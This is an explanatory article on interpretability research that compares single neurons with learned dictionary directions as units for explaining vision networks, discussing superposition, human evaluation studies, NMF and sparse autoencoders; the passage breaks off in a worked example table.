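# Neurons or learned directions as the units for interpreting neural networks: what human comparison studies can establish

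## Neurons, directions and what local and distributed codes are

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers usually pick one part of the network, find the inputs to which it responds most strongly, and attach a meaning to it, such as "dog snout" or "left-facing curve". The obvious part to pick is a single neuron. The main alternative is a direction, a weighted mixture of neurons that a separate algorithm finds. The two choices can give quite different pictures of the same network. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked 481 people to work with one picture or the other to see which made more sense to them.

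A network processes its input, such as a photograph, layer by layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer's outputs. It usually takes a weighted sum of them and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The list of all activations in a layer is called the activation vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, each photograph's activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

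A direction in that space is a list of weights, one per neuron. To see how far a photograph lies along a direction, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. A single neuron is the special case with weight 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. A basis is a set of directions that serve as axes for describing all the points, and the neuron basis has one axis per neuron. Other axes can describe the same points, just as a surveyor could record positions by north-east and south-east instead of north and east. (In linear algebra a basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 members. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, for learned sets with more or fewer.)

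### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, but argued that distributed ones are efficient and generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the same weight changes also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, whereas with one unit per animal the gorilla unit doesn't change. Hinton and his co-authors also warned that a hand-built local network can give an illusory sense of understanding if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

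Simon Thorpe's 1989 example, the standard illustration of local and distributed codes, uses neurons that are either on or off to represent coloured shapes. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) goes through Thorpe's four codes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects.

The local code uses a separate neuron for each of the sixteen objects. This is wasteful but very flexible. The code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

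The semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a green square turns on the "green" and "square" neurons. This code loses some flexibility, because a red circle together with a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square together with a blue circle.

The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off values have sixteen patterns, so each object can have its own. But a weighted sum of the neurons can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes.

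In Thorpe's semi-distributed code, one small group of neurons represents all the colours and another represents all the shapes. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean green, but A alone does not identify the colour. Similarly, D and E together mean square.

Olah argues that the traditional scale from local to distributed codes conflates two strategies, composition and superposition. Under composition, an object is a combination of independent features, each with its own neuron, as in the semi-local code. Under superposition, unrelated items share neurons, as in the highly distributed code. The two strategies compete for the same activation patterns. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, which can represent either four features that occur in any combination or sixteen items that never occur together. More generally, m neurons can represent either m freely combining features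 or a number of mutually exclusive items that grows exponentially with m. Features of real inputs fall between these extremes. Because most features are absent from most photographs, many combinations never occur, which leaves patterns free to represent extra features.

The difference between composition and superposition matters more for interpreting a network than the older scale from local to distributed codes. One can still read a compositional code neuron by neuron, even though it counts as distributed, but superposition prevents this.

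### Psychology and neuroscience

In psychology, the best-known defence of local codes is Mike Page's. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defined localist models by the presence of local representations, not by the absence of distributed ones. A model of word recognition is localist if, for every word it knows, at least one node responds maximally to that word, even if the node also responds more weakly to others. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, applied this point to a much-cited 1996 study in which Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. The number of faces that could be distinguished from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page replied that a cell tuned to his great-aunt would also respond fairly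 strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell therefore carries information about faces it does not stand for, and Page reproduced the monkey pattern with a simulated network that was localist by construction. Plaut and McClelland, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected to the localist programme on different grounds, arguing that theorists should let learning find the representations rather than decree what units mean. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, tested whether learning produces local codes. They trained small networks on artificial categories and usually found local codes in 0 to 10% of the hidden neurons.

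Neuroscience has moved the other way, towards populations of neurons. Each neuron in the motor cortex has a preferred direction of arm movement, but *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains that computing where a monkey is about to move its arm requires pooling many of them. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes the shift from the "neuron doctrine" to the "neural population doctrine", a term that Saxena and Cunningham proposed in 2019 for the view that the population is the brain's functional unit. Human recordings described in *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* support this view, because some patterns in the prefrontal cortex appeared only when the researchers analysed many recording sites together.

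### When a neuron is more than an arbitrary axis

We can ask this question more precisely about artificial networks, because we can inspect their whole mechanism. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. If each feature i has strength x_i and direction W_i, the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all the features present. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues used "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron" as their working definition, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

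These directions need not coincide with neurons, and in some layers there is no reason why they should. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows this for a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W_2W_1x. If a matrix O rotates the output of the first layer and the second layer undoes the rotation, the result, W_2O⁻¹OW_1x, is the same function with different neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a small network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The input (0, 1), for example, produces the activations (−0.34, 0.94). Rotating the axes back puts the first input on the first axis and the second input on the second. Olah calls this kind of distributed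 code trivial because the axes are rotated but the geometry is unchanged.

An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the next layer can no longer simply undo a rotation applied before the activation. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. The neurons in convolutional image networks form a privileged basis, and so do those in the multilayer perceptrons (the blocks with an activation function) of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream, the vector that its blocks read from and add to, do not have one. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

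Researchers can test how much the neuron axes matter by rotating them. *Network Dissection* (2017) applied random rotations to a 256-neuron layer of the image network AlexNet and counted the distinct visual concepts that matched at least one axis. The count fell as the rotation grew. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks trained from different random starting weights and found that they resembled each other more along their own neuron axes than along rotated ones. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) extends the test to language models, matching their axes one by one with those of other models and with brain recordings from people reading 627 sentences.

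These results limit one argument for dictionaries. Colin and colleagues write that, under superposition, interpreting single neurons may be no more principled than interpreting arbitrary directions. In AlexNet, at least, neurons did better than arbitrary directions. But a random rotation is a weak baseline, so this result is little evidence of how neurons would compare with directions chosen by an algorithm.

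### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many different unrelated features. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This is possible because, although an n-dimensional space can have only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Sharing causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. Interference does little harm if features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

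Elhage and colleagues observed this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Their models are tiny, and they said it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

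Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer has as many features as neurons, but the features are rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron will look mixed. It also describes a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. These features are in superposition, even though none is spread over several neurons.

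In an older sense that goes back to Paul Smolensky's 1990 work, "superposition" means only that the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. In an image network, the activation vectors for the elephant and the ball added up approximately to the vector for the two together. Further examples showed the same, but the raw pixels did not add up this way. Additivity of this kind can hold even when neurons are plentiful, but the newer meaning of "superposition" also requires a shortage of them.

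An example shows how having fewer neurons than features makes a neuron harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: wheels with direction (1, 0), fur with direction (0, 1), and lettering with direction (0.7, 0.7). Neuron 1's activation is then wheels + 0.7 × lettering, and neuron 2's is fur + 0.7 × lettering. Here are six images with one feature each.

| Image | Feature and strength | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Along (0.7, 0.7) |
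|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | wheels, 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Shop sign | lettering, 1.6 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.57 |
| Bicycle | wheels, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Newspaper | lettering, 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Cat | fur, 1.3 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Rabbit | fur, 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The top images for neuron 1 are a tractor, a shop sign, a bicycle and a newspaper. A person looking for a common pattern will find two or none. Along the direction (0.7, 0.7), the shop sign and the newspaper score clearly highest. The cat and the tractor come next, some way behind, because of interference.

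The mix of images at the top of the list depends on the strengths of the features. If lettering had never exceeded a strength of 1.0, it could not have pushed neuron 1 above 0.7, and the top images would all have been wheels. Judged by those images alone, the neuron would have seemed monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic.

Dictionary learning can go further than the last column of the table. It looks for a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. It would describe the shop sign's vector (1.12, 1.12) as 1.6 times lettering, with no wheels and no fur. The wheels coefficient would therefore be zero for the shop sign, even though the dictionary's wheels direction is exactly the same as that of neuron 1, whose activation is 1.12. This description could be wrong, because a stuffed dog on wheels, with wheels and fur both at 1.12, would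 produce the same vector. Two activations cannot determine the values of three features, and the method selects lettering because it is sparser to use one active feature than two.

### Two sets of axes

Colin and colleagues first posted their study under a title that contrasted "local" with "distributed" representations. Their 2026 version uses the terms "neuron-based" and "dictionary-based", which are better because a dictionary's code is distributed in one sense and local in another. A dictionary element, such as one for lettering, is distributed over neurons, but researchers interpret it just as they interpret a neuron, by collecting its top images and looking for one meaning. Relative to the dictionary's own axes, the code is about as local as the codes Page favors.

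Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already called the two terms a poor taxonomy, and *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* observes that almost all representations are local with respect to some properties of the data and distributed with respect to others. Learned directions also differ in how close they lie to a neuron axis. Colin and colleagues measure this with Hoyer's sparsity index, which for a direction d over p neurons is (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1), where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector. In the example above, wheels and fur score 1, since each lies on a neuron axis, and lettering scores 0, since it is spread evenly over both neurons.

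Human comparison studies therefore compare two sets of axes, neurons and learned directions, and participants interpret both one axis at a time. The studies don't test the neuroscientists' population view, that meaning may lie in the joint state of many units, because a participant who sees the top images of a dictionary element is still looking at a single unit.

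## Why interpretability is judged by people

Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions by testing people instead of using a formula, such as one that measures how few units are active at a time. The argument for testing people has four steps, which different researchers contributed over the preceding years.

1. An explanation is for someone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms "to a human". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes explanation as partly a social process, in which an explainer gives an explainee enough information to understand what caused an event.
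2. Whether the explanation succeeds depends on what that person can then recognise, predict or do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), an earlier paper by Colin and others, turns this idea into an experiment. Participants study examples of a model's predictions together with explanations, and then have to predict the model's output for a new image with no explanation to help them.
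3. So anyone who calls one basis more interpretable than another is making a claim about people, namely that they can do more with explanations in that basis. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, insists that such claims must fix a specific definition. Colin and colleagues fix one: a basis is more interpretable if people can more reliably spot the common pattern in its units' top images and find it again in new images.
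4. A claim about people needs evidence from people. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, draw this conclusion for visual explanations in general.

The argument depends partly on how "interpretable" is defined, and no experiment can refute someone who uses it to mean "sparse". But Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, traces the demand for interpretability to goals that nobody can fully put into a formula, such as fairness, or safety in every situation a system might meet. People want explanations so that they can check such things for themselves, and a formula for interpretability that ignores whether they can do so doesn't measure what they wanted.

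People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so a true statement that answers one person's question can be useless to someone with a different question. In Miller's main example, a program labels pictures of arthropods, and a user asks why it called one of them a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the user later objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program has to give a different answer, that it only classifies arthropods.

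Human studies also have to measure more than people's opinions of explanations. Kim and colleagues tested four methods of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate. Just asking participants whether the explanations were good would have led to a much more favorable conclusion.

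Researchers also cannot stand in for the participants. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps lay users. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with ProtoTree, a bird classifier designed to be interpretable. For each image, it makes up to ten decisions in a tree of 511 decision nodes, each time checking whether the image contains something similar to a stored image patch. This overwhelmed participants in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues had participants in the main study make only the last two decisions.

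### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three grades. One of these, application-grounded evaluation, tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations, and the experimenter would measure whether they catch more errors. The baseline should be how well human-written explanations help with the same task.

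A human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simpler task that lay participants can do. The experimenter can ask them which of two explanations is better, what the model will output for a given input, or how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and scores explanations by a formal proxy, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model being evaluated.

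Recognising a pattern in a unit's top images is a human-grounded task. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" to mean a task in which people pick the explanation they find better. In the forced-choice task of Colin and colleagues, people instead pick which of two new images strongly activates the unit, so there is a right answer. This is closer to predicting the model's output, except that participants predict the activation of a single unit.

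It is hard to know how well results on a simple task carry over to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the simple task to keep the essence of the application, but they list identifying that essence as an open problem. Being able to see that a unit responds to lettering may or may not help someone work out why a network misreads an X-ray. Users also differ in expertise and available time. A doctor making a decision at the bedside needs an explanation they can grasp quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

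Evaluations without participants are much cheaper, so researchers want to know when they can rely on them. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) tested this for three methods that score each pixel by its importance to a network's prediction. They uncovered photographs of faces step by step, most important pixels first, from 5% of the image up to 60%. At each step, 62 crowdworkers classified the face as angry or happy, or said they didn't know. Biessmann and Refiano also measured how well the network classified the same partly covered images, a common way to score such methods without people.

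The automated scores did not rank the three methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to participants. The choice of method made a large difference to participants. When only 6 to 15% of the pixels were visible, participants who saw pixels chosen by guided backpropagation were almost twice as certain of their answers as those who saw pixels chosen by the plain gradient method.

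This study was small and tested heatmaps rather than units, and the network was poor at telling the two emotions apart. It still shows that a plausible proxy can fail. Researchers therefore don't all need to recruit participants, but somebody needs to have compared the proxy with what people can do.

### Recognising, naming, predicting and correcting

"Understanding a unit" can mean at least four things. Suppose the lettering direction from the earlier example, whose top images were a shop sign and a newspaper, belongs to a network that classifies street scenes.

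A person who recognises the pattern can tell that a road sign belongs with the top images and a tree does not, even if they can't name what the images share.

People name the pattern when they give it a label such as "lettering". Lipton calls a model decomposable if every part has an intuitive explanation of this sort. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A name is easy to write down and pass on, but it may be too broad or too narrow. If the unit responds only to Latin capitals, people who know it as "lettering" will wrongly expect it to respond to an Arabic newspaper.

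To predict the model's output, a person also has to know how the network uses lettering. It might, for example, classify a bus with an advertisement on its side as a shop. Knowing what activates the unit is not enough, because later layers may give the unit little weight or combine it with many others. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, which is impossible for a large network in any basis.

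Correcting the model means changing it to stop it mistaking buses for shops, for instance by suppressing the lettering unit when wheels are present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely.

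These abilities do not always build on one another. For example, an engineer can discover by trial and error that deleting a certain unit removes a mistake, without ever learning what the unit responds to.

Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments only had to recognise patterns. The 2024 version of the paper calls the score a "loose proxy" for interpretability and notes that people can group images correctly without understanding why the images belong together. The 2026 version uses "interpretability" for what the experiments measure, but defines it narrowly as visual coherence that people can recognise.

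### Is a correct account correct whoever reads it?

One could object that interpretability shouldn't depend on an audience, because an account of how a neural network works, like an account of how an engine works, is right or wrong whether or not anybody reads it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. None of these steps requires a layperson to find the result easy to understand.

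Correctness is not enough to choose between neurons and dictionaries of learned directions. A layer's neuron activations are its complete state, while a dictionary only approximates that state. If completeness were all that mattered, no dictionary could be better than the neuron basis.

A complete description can also be nearly useless. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped all its neurons and their connections, but they could not tell from the map alone how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. A file of all a network's weights is complete in the same sense, and anyone who has the network already has that file.

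He and colleagues borrow a remedy from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of describing a system. For a cash register, the first level is what it does, which is add numbers. The second is how it adds them, starting with the last digits and carrying. The third is the gears or silicon circuits that perform those steps. All three descriptions are correct, but a shopkeeper, a programmer and a repairer would each want a different one.

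So reverse engineering does have an audience, as Sharkey and colleagues already imply by defining understanding in terms of what people can do with their knowledge. But that audience may be specialists who can spend months on a single network, and a short online test with members of the public could be a poor guide to what would help those specialists.

### Does legibility reward the familiar?

A more serious worry is that networks and people may rely on different concepts. A test of legibility would then favour units that match what people already know. Sharkey and colleagues collect several examples. Image networks tend to recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) with a Fourier transform,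 a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A basis that separated the components of that calculation would be excellent for explaining the network, but most people could not interpret it.

Recognition tests measure whether people can see a pattern, not whether the pattern is a sensible way to identify an animal. People can easily see wrinkled skin and fingers, even though they wouldn't define elephants or fish by them. The elephant and fish examples are therefore a weaker objection to these tests than they seem.

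The modular addition network is a harder case, though its researchers eventually understood it. People can learn unfamiliar patterns if they get the chance, and the participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* saw examples before the test. The participants in Colin and colleagues' later study had much less opportunity to learn, since they saw each unit in only one trial. Colin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that learning a complex visual pattern usually takes practice with feedback.

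People may be unable to recognize some patterns even with practice. Lipton mentions that changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph. If a unit responds to changes like these, no set of example photographs will let people work out what it detects.

The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from low scores. When participants fail on a unit, we learn only that these people could not interpret it from these images. The unit may still play a precise role that a graph or an equation would make clear. The objection applies less to high scores, because participants who reliably pick the right image have found something that goes with the unit's activation, whether or not it is familiar.

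### What if the reader is another AI system?

Machines rather than people may read the explanations, in which case what people find easy may not matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists six research orientations in interpretability, including automated interpretability, which uses automation to scale up discovery, and introspective interpretability, in which models interpret themselves.

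Some research uses automated scores in place of human judgments of interpretability. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) starts from the premise that interpretability is "intimately tied to human judgment", since many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions that one could write down. It measures interpretability by the accuracy of human participants before simulating such experiments on a computer. An automated score used this way is accurate only to the extent that it agrees with people.

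An AI system might instead read the units for its own use, for example to find and repair a fault in another model. The four-step argument still works if we replace "people" with "that system". The explanation succeeds if it helps the system predict or correct the model, and the evidence has to come from testing that system. We would learn little about this from human studies. A machine can track far more units at once than a person can, so it might not need each unit to have a single meaning, and it might do just as well with neurons as with learned directions.

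How much this limits human studies depends on how much of the checking people want to do themselves. Barez and colleagues discuss governance concerns about automated interpretability and ways to combine it with human analysis, so they evidently expect people to keep doing some of the checking.

### Intelligible to people and used by the model

Units should matter to the model's decisions as well as being easy for people to read. In the 2024 version of their paper, Colin and colleagues proposed that the best basis for interpretability is one whose features are closer to those that people can interpret and are also "demonstrably more important for decision-making by the model". In the 2026 version, they keep both requirements but separate them. How interpretable a basis is depends only on what people can recognise, and involvement in the model's decisions is a further condition that the tested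 units must meet.

Whether people can understand a unit and whether it affects the network's output are separate questions. Suppose a network's score for "shop" is 2 × unit A + 0 × unit B. The top images for unit B all show zebra stripes, and everyone sees the pattern, but deleting the unit doesn't change the score. The top images for unit A are a cactus, a mirror and a shop sign, and nobody can say what they have in common, but deleting the unit reduces the score to zero.

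There are real cases of both kinds. ProtoTree's classifications come from its tree of decisions, but the pilot participants could not cope with the tree. In the other direction, Lipton describes a system in which a second model explains in words the strategy of an agent trained by trial and error. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations, so what it produces may sound plausible without describing how the agent decides. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy readers may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are convincing but misleading.

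People judge a single unit by the images that activate it, and the layers before the unit determine which images those are. The images don't show how later layers use the unit. However well participants recognise patterns, researchers still have to intervene in the network, or calculate how sensitive its output is to the unit, to find out whether the unit matters.

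## How neuron-level and dictionary-level explanations are made

Participants in a human study see only images that researchers have picked or created to illustrate a neuron or direction, so their scores depend on those images as well as on the unit itself. Researchers illustrate neurons and dictionary elements in much the same way. But neurons are already part of the network, while researchers have to compute the dictionary, and the result depends on settings that the network does not determine.

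### Top images and synthetic images

The usual way to explain a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. In a convolutional network, the "neuron" is usually a channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position and so has a grid of activations for each image. Researchers reduce the grid to one number, such as its mean or maximum. The choice affects the ranking, because a small but perfect match scores high on the maximum, while a texture that fills the picture scores high on the mean. Colin and colleagues ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each trial, they showed nine images chosen at random from the neuron's top 150.

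Because many things occur together in real photographs, a neuron whose top images all show sailing boats could be responding to sails, water or the horizon. Feature visualization tries to separate the cause from the things that usually appear with it by creating an image from scratch. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the researcher starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation. They then adjust all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat.

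Without further constraints, this produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but contains nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. They can also restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to know whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the constraint.

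A synthetic image is also a single extreme example. For one neuron in the image network GoogLeNet, the synthetic image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron apparently responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it most supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another neuron, the same method produced cats, foxes and cars.

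### What the top of the range leaves out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the images that activate it most. They set the channels of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero one at a time. For each ImageNet validation image, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Then they added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

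| Images included | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Fifteen images are 0.03% of the set. Each has almost nine times the effect of an average image, but together they account for very little of the neuron's total effect. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer. These totals include many tiny changes in both directions, and a user might not need all of them explained.

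The more serious problem is that a neuron's weaker activations can have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Anyone who sees only its top images will conclude that it detects snow, and a test that uses only strongly activating images will confirm this. Similarly, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for labelling neurons automatically, found that its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different concepts.

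Part of that decline is unavoidable. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per category, or 0.1% of the set, so even a perfect detector for one category would have images from other categories in its top 1%. This may be why the decline was smaller for simple properties such as colours, which occur in many categories.

The top-ranked images can also mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that a unit's top nine images may show only one of several kinds of pattern that activate it. Some researchers therefore explain a wider range of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) explains neurons at different levels of activation, and Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. These descriptions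 are more complete but harder to understand quickly.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

To build a dictionary, researchers first stack the activation vectors of n images into a table A, with one row per image and one column for each of the layer's p neurons. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the method that Colin and colleagues used, looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

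minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖_F, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

D has p rows and k columns, where k is chosen by the researcher. Each column is a dictionary element, a list of weights with one for each neuron. Z has n rows and k columns. Row i of Z is the code for image i, and the entry in column j is the amount of element j in that image. Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped, so ZDᵀ has the same shape as A. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so minimising it also minimises the total squared reconstruction error.

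Because no entry may be negative, elements can add to each other but not cancel out. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) argues that this tends to make both tables sparse, so that each image is represented by few elements and each element involves few neurons.

CRAFT is a complete procedure built around NMF. It works as follows.

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to some class, such as "chain saw". These include images that the network classifies wrongly, since the aim is to explain the network and not the correct labels.
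2. Cut the images into smaller crops, run the crops through the network, and average each channel over all positions.
3. Factorise the resulting table with NMF.
4. Illustrate each element with the crops that have the largest coefficients for it.

For "chain saw", the elements appeared to represent the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. To describe a new image, CRAFT keeps D fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the image's activations. If an element is hard to understand, the researcher can take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. This may split the element into simpler parts.

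Colin and colleagues adapted this procedure to compare dictionary elements with neurons. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a dictionary of ten elements from the layer's activations on those images, and tested one of the ten. Each dictionary therefore describes the layer only on the small part of the data where one neuron is highly active.

Colin and colleagues preferred NMF to sparse autoencoders because it suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. These activations are never negative, and neither are NMF's elements. A sparse autoencoder can learn elements with negative entries, such as (1, −0.2) in a two-neuron layer, which point in directions where no activation vector can lie. The researchers also considered NMF more stable and less sensitive to training settings.

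The first argument is not decisive, because a sum of elements can be a possible activation vector even if the elements are not. For example, 1.04 × (1, −0.2) + 0.21 × (−0.2, 1) is approximately (1, 0). NMF cannot find a feature that works partly by reducing some neurons' activations, because the feature's direction needs negative weights. NMF also requires non-negative activations, and many networks have negative ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later study of six vision transformers, used sparse autoencoders instead.

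### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to compress activations into sparse codes and rebuild the activations from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, set out the two most common versions. With the symbols adapted to match those above, the encoder and decoder are

z = σ(W_e(a − b) + b_e)

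â = W_d z + b_d.

Here a is the activation vector for one input, z is its code, and â is the reconstruction. The SAE learns the weight matrices W_e and W_d and the bias vectors b, b_e and b_d. The columns of W_d are the dictionary elements, so W_d corresponds to D and z corresponds to a row of Z. The function σ sets many entries of the code to zero.

In the ReLU version, σ replaces negative entries with zero, and training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ, which the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active elements and a less accurate reconstruction. In the TopK version, σ keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing K.

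The researcher also sets the number of elements, often by multiplying the number of neurons by a chosen expansion factor. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tried factors from 1 to 64. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used a factor of 10, which gave 7,680 elements for most of the models, and set K to 38. The dictionaries in the comparison with neurons had only ten elements each.

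*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that NMF, SAEs and two older methods, K-means clustering and principal component analysis, all approximate A by ZDᵀ under different constraints. In K-means, each image uses exactly one element, with a coefficient of 1. Principal component analysis requires the elements to be perpendicular. SAEs limit the number of active elements and compute the codes with a trained encoder, which lets them learn from very large datasets in small batches. On four vision models, SAEs also rebuilt activations more accurately than the older methods at the same sparsity.

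Once they have a dictionary, researchers rank inputs by an element's coefficient instead of a neuron's activation, and again look at only the top ones. Using a dictionary therefore does not solve the problem that researchers do not see the weaker activations.

### Three images, two dictionaries

A small example shows how much the researcher's settings matter. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three images produce the activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The table gives each image's code under a two-element dictionary and a three-element dictionary.

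| Activation vector | Code with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
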